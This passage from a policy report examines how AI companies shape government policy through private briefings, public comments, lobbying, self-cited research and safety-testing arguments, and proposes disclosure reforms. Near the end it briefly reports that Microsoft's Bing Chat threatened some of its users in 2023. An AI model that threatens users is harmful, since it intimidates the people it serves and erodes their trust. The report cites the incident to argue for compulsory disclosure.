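| White House tests and accord, 2026 | Text of the accord; test framework secret | Signatories' names | No | None known | Government runs the cyber tests; companies pay the accord's auditors | Shorter testing period, cause disputed |
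| EU code of practice, 2024–25 | Three drafts and final code; no workshop minutes | Through the register | No | Yes, with less access | Independent experts wrote the text | Strongest; a known request came before the change |
| Four developers, Commons hearing, 2026 | Letters, hearing and report | Employers | Not usual | Former employees and officials | AISI's tests, with the companies' consent | Ten gaps in the committee's report; no bill yet |

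The routes that carry the most sensitive information mostly have the weakest disclosure. The House briefings and the work for NATO have the fewest entries. But sensitivity does not fully explain the weak disclosure. The homeland security researchers' closed demonstration in April 2026 gave outsiders more information than the companies' briefings did, and a closed hearing can cover classified subjects and still produce a transcript.

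Oaths seem to make little difference to whether outsiders can trace what happened to the advice. The advice is easiest to trace in the EU code and in Mindgard's work for DSIT, where no one was under oath but officials published successive versions of a text. After a House hearing, by contrast, the next text may be a bill that another committee wrote six months later.

Independent checks are scarce on every route, including sworn public testimony such as Graham's on the espionage campaign.

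### What needs to stay secret

Some of the secrecy is necessary. If a company shows legislators an unrepaired flaw in the software that runs water pumps, attackers could use a public transcript to find it. Classified briefings can reveal how an intelligence agency got its information. Victims of a break-in may stop reporting if a committee publishes their names, and officials sometimes ask better questions when they can admit privately that they do not understand.

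Companies also want to protect trade secrets. At the May 2025 hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, argued that compulsory disclosure would discourage innovation and help foreign adversaries. He also distrusted confidential disclosure, calling a protective order "just a promise" that people had historically not kept. His point applies to model weights and training data, but it is a weak argument against publishing the name of an executive who met a committee.

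The committee could publish the date and attendees of the water pump briefing, along with the company's related products and policy requests, the same week without helping an attacker. It could release the technical part once most utilities had installed the repair, and withhold anything that exposed an intelligence source. Most objections to disclosure concern only the technical and classified parts.

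### Possible reforms

The easiest change would be to require a conflict-of-interest statement from everyone who briefs a committee, in public or in private. House committees can add to the Truth in Testimony rule without a full House vote, and some have. The Natural Resources Committee makes witnesses disclose litigation involving the federal government, and the Foreign Affairs Committee asks about foreign government contracts still under negotiation. If the Homeland Security Committee had applied both requirements to briefings, Anthropic would have had to mention its lawsuits against the Pentagon in May 2026. A better statement would also cover products that the requested policy would help sell.

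Penalties have been harder to adopt. In November 2021 the Republican congressman Jim Banks proposed barring witnesses who knowingly hid foreign payments, but his resolution would also have narrowed the disclosure of fiduciary posts to those at organisations that took foreign money, according to Legilist (2021). Axios' *First look* (2021) described it as likely to affect many think-tank experts. The House did not adopt the resolution, which would not have addressed the case of an American company with an American product to sell.

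Attendance logs would cost little to keep, and they could follow the White House visitor logs that the Obama and Biden administrations published, with exceptions for sensitive meetings. Logs would record who gets access but not what anyone said, and some conversations might move to the telephone. A log of the Mythos demonstration would still have recorded basic facts, such as how many members came.

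Delayed publication would do more, provided that committees keep a transcript and set a review date in advance. Without a date, nobody has much reason to go back to the transcript. Security researchers already work to deadlines. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Ninety days would be too short for many AI briefings, because software makers are slow to fix the flaws that models find. Committees could review the technical part of a briefing every six months and publish the policy requests immediately.

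Even with all these measures, legislators would need their own technical staff to judge whether a company is right. Congress had such staff in its Office of Technology Assessment until it defunded the office in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, its auditor, now has a smaller team for science and technology. Such staff could have asked in May which software Mythos had examined and how many of its findings were false. They would be expensive to hire, and companies would keep trying to recruit them. They would also need access to the models, which even AISI has no right to.

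## What research shows about company-supplied evidence

Researchers have looked for patterns across many companies' claims, while technical staff in Congress could test one company's claims at a time. Public comments to federal agencies are the easiest place to look for these patterns, because each company writes its own text and anyone can usually read it.

### What companies put in writing

Tran and colleagues counted the sources cited in comments that agencies requested on AI. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 consultations and dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, about four in five of which came from individuals. They also removed near-identical letters from mass campaigns, files without readable text, and reports attached to a commenter's main letter. Businesses sent 709 of the remaining 2,664 comments, more than any other group.

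A comment can cite a source through a link, a footnote or a reference list. The team wrote separate instructions for each and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract the citations. They then checked its accuracy on 101 comments they had marked up by hand. Gemini found about 90% of the sentences marked as citing a source, and 82% of the sentences it picked were correct. For links and footnotes, both figures were close to 81%. Errors this large would make an exact count unreliable, but they matter less when comparing groups, unless Gemini made more errors on one group's comments than on another's.

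The researchers then sorted the sources by type, mostly with simple rules about web addresses and legal formats. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched the web for 2,714 sources that the rules could not classify, and the team kept the 1,355 high-confidence answers. They checked 623 of those by hand and found three wrong.

Longer comments cite more sources, so the main result compares comments of the same, typical length. A business cited about four sources in a comment of that length. Multiplying that number by each group's ratio gives the other figures.

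| Who commented | Citations compared with a business | Expected citations |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

The estimates are rough, and the university figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 13. The study cannot reliably rank the four highest groups against each other, but all four clearly rank above business. Doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4, so a company would have to write roughly twice as much as a university to cite as many sources.

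Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone produce the simplest form of information capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical literature. They also observed that companies often call for "evidence-based" policy while supplying less evidence than almost anyone else.

The gap may have more innocent explanations. An engineer who describes how her company's system works may have nothing to cite. Companies may leave the documentation to their trade associations, which cited more than the companies did. The researchers also excluded attachments, so a firm that sent a short letter with a long technical report attached would appear to have supplied very little.

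### Citing their own work

Business commenters cited research by their own staff 117 times, and 75 of those citations (64%) were to *preprints*, papers published before peer review. The share was 49% for civil society and 39% for universities.

Preprints are normal in AI, so that finding is less damning than it sounds. They made up 42% of all the research citations, and about 44% of them have since passed peer review. The business figure also rests on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues, whose own paper is a preprint, suggest studying it further.

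Universities cited themselves in 40% of their references to research and businesses in 16%, although the researchers write in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often. When the researchers also counted references to organisations' own websites, 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade bodies. Heavy self-citation seems to be a habit of particular organisations more than of industry.

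The study covers only comments, and most of the advice in the cases from Washington, London and NATO was given in other ways. It also measures what commenters cited, not whether anyone found it convincing. In a survey that Tran and colleagues mention, 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. A company that supplied its own test results without citations would score zero, even though it might be the most useful commenter of all.

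The researchers' data do not record which policies a comment supports, so it is a stretch for them to call civil society groups honest brokers based on the variety of their sources. A campaign group can cite many kinds of source and still ask for only one policy.

### Witnesses, lobbyists and meetings

Industry may have a larger advantage outside public comments. Tran and colleagues name the media, lobbying and congressional testimony. For testimony, they rely on Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the themes raised in the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024.

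Committee panels can be one-sided. At the House Homeland Security Committee's public hearings of December 2023, December 2025 and June 2026, eleven of the twelve witnesses worked for companies, an investment firm or a body that companies fund. The twelfth was Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. By contrast, company staff were four of the eleven witnesses when the Commons committee questioned developers in October 2026. Four hearings are far too few to describe either legislature, but they show that a committee can choose a more balanced panel.

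Counts of lobbyists are better, though dated. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites figures from the campaign group Public Citizen showing that 120% more lobbyists worked on AI in Washington in 2023 than in 2022. Industry had hired 85% of them. In Brussels, companies accounted for 77% of the meetings on AI that senior Commission members registered in 2023. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) reports that the number of companies lobbying on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2024.

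Spending on AI lobbying is harder to total, because each company reports one sum for all its American federal lobbying. OpenAI reported about $1.76 million for 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and presumably spent nearly all of it on AI. Meta reported more than $24 million, but its filings do not separate spending on AI from spending on children's safety, advertising or tax.

These figures don't measure success. Political scientists once found little sign that businesses had more influence than others over federal rules, but later studies with better data found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, did have more. An agency's citation of a comment doesn't prove that the comment had influence. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules and found that in about two-thirds of the places where an agency cited a public comment, it had not changed the binding text. He thinks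 agencies cite comments, including ones they reject, partly to protect themselves in court.

### What policy experts say about influence

Much company influence leaves no record to count, so Wei and colleagues asked people who see it happen. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

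The experts mentioned *agenda-setting* in 15 interviews, more than any other method. Agenda-setting means influencing which problems officials think about before anyone has proposed a rule. A British expert described companies holding workshops for policymakers that framed which harms matter. Direct advocacy, including private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academic research in ten. Nine experts mentioned companies releasing information selectively or withholding it. Only one mentioned companies overwhelming officials with more material than they could read.

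That contrast fits the public comments. Both studies suggest that if companies control what officials know about AI, they do it mostly by withholding information. A company that keeps its incident logs and test results private doesn't need to overwhelm officials with documents.

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing at which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials as witnesses. The witnesses offered "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company. The staffer thought companies preferred to argue over technical details, and compared this to disputing the military's statistics with the military. This is difficult for a committee because the details often matter and the company knows more of them.

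Most of the experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation to shut out competitors, the charge that David Sacks and Andrew Ferguson have made. An economist among them said such barriers hardly matter in an industry where training a single model can cost a billion dollars.

The interviews are evidence of what informed people believed in early 2024, before the EU code and Trump's accord. The researchers showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy before asking which ones mattered, and this may have prompted some answers. No developer was there to reply. Even so, most of these fairly critical observers did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

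### Safety research as an argument against rules

Yew and Judge studied one kind of agenda-setting that does leave a written record. They borrowed an idea from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that companies can use technology, as well as lobbyists, to lower what the law costs them. In their account, AI companies use safety tests in this way, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

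1. A company promises to add safeguards once tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.
2. It describes the tests as rigorous enough for the promise to be trustworthy.
3. It also describes the science behind the tests as too young to write into law.
4. It pays for research to improve the tests, and that research makes the voluntary promise look more credible.

OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science of evaluating AI risks was "nascent". In 2024, while California was considering SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the youth of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early."

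Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless, and Amodei was probably right that the science was immature, given how thin the evidence in Garraghan's review was. But the argument becomes suspect when a company never says what would make the science mature enough. Anthropic did drop the argument, and by October 2026 it was telling MPs that safety rules should be compulsory. Google was still making a similar point that month, when Alice Friend declined to give New York's councillors the odds of a catastrophe, though a government can require incident reports without knowing those odds.

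Yew and Judge also compare company-backed testing to the credit-rating agencies before the 2007 financial crash, which earned their fees from the banks whose bonds they rated. The comparison fits the auditors under Trump's accord better than it fits AISI, because the companies will pay those auditors. But AISI often keeps its results secret, so the public can't tell whether a test found no problems or found some that were quietly fixed.

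### Undisclosed interests in policy papers

Academics can argue an industry's case without readers knowing about their ties to it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined an article in which seventeen researchers asked governments to hold major AI rules to a high standard of evidence. The article did not disclose that five of them had ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research, and others had co-founded AI or data companies, including Databricks and Together.ai.

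In October 2024 the article gained a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving their own views. The note did not name those authors or the companies. People in the field would have known some of these roles, but a legislator's assistant probably would not. A House witness would have to declare such a role, while someone writing an article that the same committee reads only has to meet the publisher's disclosure rules.

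Casper and colleagues fear that calls for more evidence will delay regulation, as they did with tobacco and climate change. They print three unlabelled statements urging caution: one from a doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047. The striking resemblance between them proves little about motive, because someone who honestly thinks the evidence is weak will use much the same words as someone paid to say so. The missing disclosures therefore matter more than the phrasing.

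The proposed remedy is for officials who lack evidence to begin with rules that produce it, such as requirements to document systems and disclose problems. This is sensible whatever companies' motives are, and a company that sincerely wants evidence-based policy should find such rules hard to oppose.

### How reliable are vendors' threat claims?

AI security vendors have a different incentive from developers, because frightening threats help them sell protection. The best-known research on this covers cyber security more broadly. In 2021, Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay compared security firms' public reports with those of independent research centres. They found that the firms concentrated on sophisticated attacks against prominent victims and neglected attacks on charities, activists and journalists, who cannot afford expensive protection. Even if each report is accurate,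 officials who read only the firms' reports will get a distorted picture of who is under attack.

A 2025 working paper by researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and the security vendor Safe Security claimed that criminals had used AI in about 80% of some 2,800 ransomware attacks. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, criticized the evidence, and other specialists agreed with him. MIT took the paper down and said that the authors were revising it. The university's name had made a vendor's statistic look independent. Critics could not have challenged the number if the company had presented it to a committee's staff in private.

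Swanson, Hansen and NCC Group each made a smaller exaggeration in a later version of a claim, and none of these slips made the threat look less serious. But Garraghan and Meserole both played down how new the dangers were, so a commercial interest does not determine what an expert will say.

It helps to ask what kind of claim a vendor is making:

- **A flaw in a particular program** is the easiest to check. Someone else can reproduce it, as the software's maintainers did with most of the flaws that ENISA's review found.
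- **An account of a break-in** depends on logs that usually only the company and the victim hold. Anthropic's report on the Chinese espionage campaign is a claim of this sort, and a government agency could test it by asking the victims.
- **A statement about how common a threat is** needs a fair sample of all attacks. A vendor sees its own customers, so it seldom has one.

A committee can give considerable weight to a vendor's demonstration of a flaw but very little to a percentage from that vendor, even when the same witness presents both.

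### Testing the charge of capture

Some writers think regulatory capture has already happened. AI Now Institute, a research and campaign group, claims in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* that the American government let itself be persuaded to regulate AI "in lockstep with" industry's experts. It points to the safety research agreements that the US AI Safety Institute signed with companies in 2024. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) goes further, describing the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

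Daniel Carpenter's point that agreement does not prove capture counts against both. A government needs a developer's consent to test its model, so it might sign such an agreement no matter how independent it was. California's record is also mixed. Large parts of the industry fought SB 1047, but the legislature passed it, and the governor then vetoed it.

It is also hard to agree on what counts as harm to the public. Wei and colleagues' experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that legislators should pass fewer laws aimed at particular technologies, partly because large companies will influence them. His proposal for avoiding capture is close to the weak rules that most of the experts would call capture.

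Critics can reply that Carpenter's test is unfair to them because successful agenda-setting leaves few traces. If a company persuades officials that AI risk means hackers and biological weapons, nobody will draft a clause on other dangers, so lobbyists will have nothing to delete. This is a reasonable point, but on its own it would let critics find capture everywhere, because they could count a lack of evidence in their favour.

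In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched for keywords in the technical documents of seven leading model families and in papers from the main AI conferences between 2022 and 2025. In the companies' documents, cyber security and weapons got more attention over time, while chatbot addiction and the loss of human skills got hardly any. In 2025, only ten of about 18,000 conference papers dealt with AI's effects on thinking or mental health. As far as anyone knows, the private sessions in Congress also covered only hackers, weapons and China.

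Chalkidis and Søgaard list company influence as one possible explanation for the pattern. Their other suggestions are that companies work on harms the law already covers and that researchers prefer harms that are easy to measure. Hackers and weapons also fall within a homeland security committee's remit. The pattern would be better evidence that companies set the agenda if officials had worried about addiction first and dropped the subject after meeting the companies.

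The companies' best defence is that officials have to listen to them because only they have the facts, which is often true. Dickinson accepts that the companies have this advantage, and warns that regulators who lack knowledge must get it from the industry they regulate. He would rather leave new harms to courts and general law. Courts can at least force a company to hand over documents, but normally only after someone has been harmed and sued.

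Casper and colleagues start from the same shortage and call for compulsory disclosure. Their example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, a search assistant that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft patched the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Only the company had the facts, because no law required it to share them. Companies' knowledge explains why officials consult them, but it is a poor reason to consult nobody else.

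The evidence that could separate these explanations is fairly ordinary. The cut in the testing period under Trump's executive order, from 90 days to at most 30, makes a good example. Three kinds of record would help:

- **An earlier memo.** If officials had proposed 30 days before any company objected, the companies probably did not cause the change.
- **A technical reason.** If the companies persuaded officials that tests take three weeks, and government testers agreed, that was expert advice doing its job.
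- **A dissent.** If the testers had said that they needed 90 days and their superiors cut the period after calls from executives, with no other reason on file, the companies' influence would be hard to deny.

The third record would still prove only influence. Proving capture would also require evidence that the influence harmed the public, for example because a model released after 30 days turned out to have a dangerous ability that the testers would have found by day 60. The government could keep the dates and results needed to check this without revealing the tests themselves.

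Disagreements between companies offer another way to test whether access influences governments, because the companies cannot all get what they want. In London, Anthropic and OpenAI supported binding rules, while Google and Meta did not. If governments repeatedly side with whichever company has had more private meetings, regardless of what the independent evidence favours, then access is probably influencing their decisions. Researchers could make this comparison across dozens of decisions, but they would need to know who met whom, and when.
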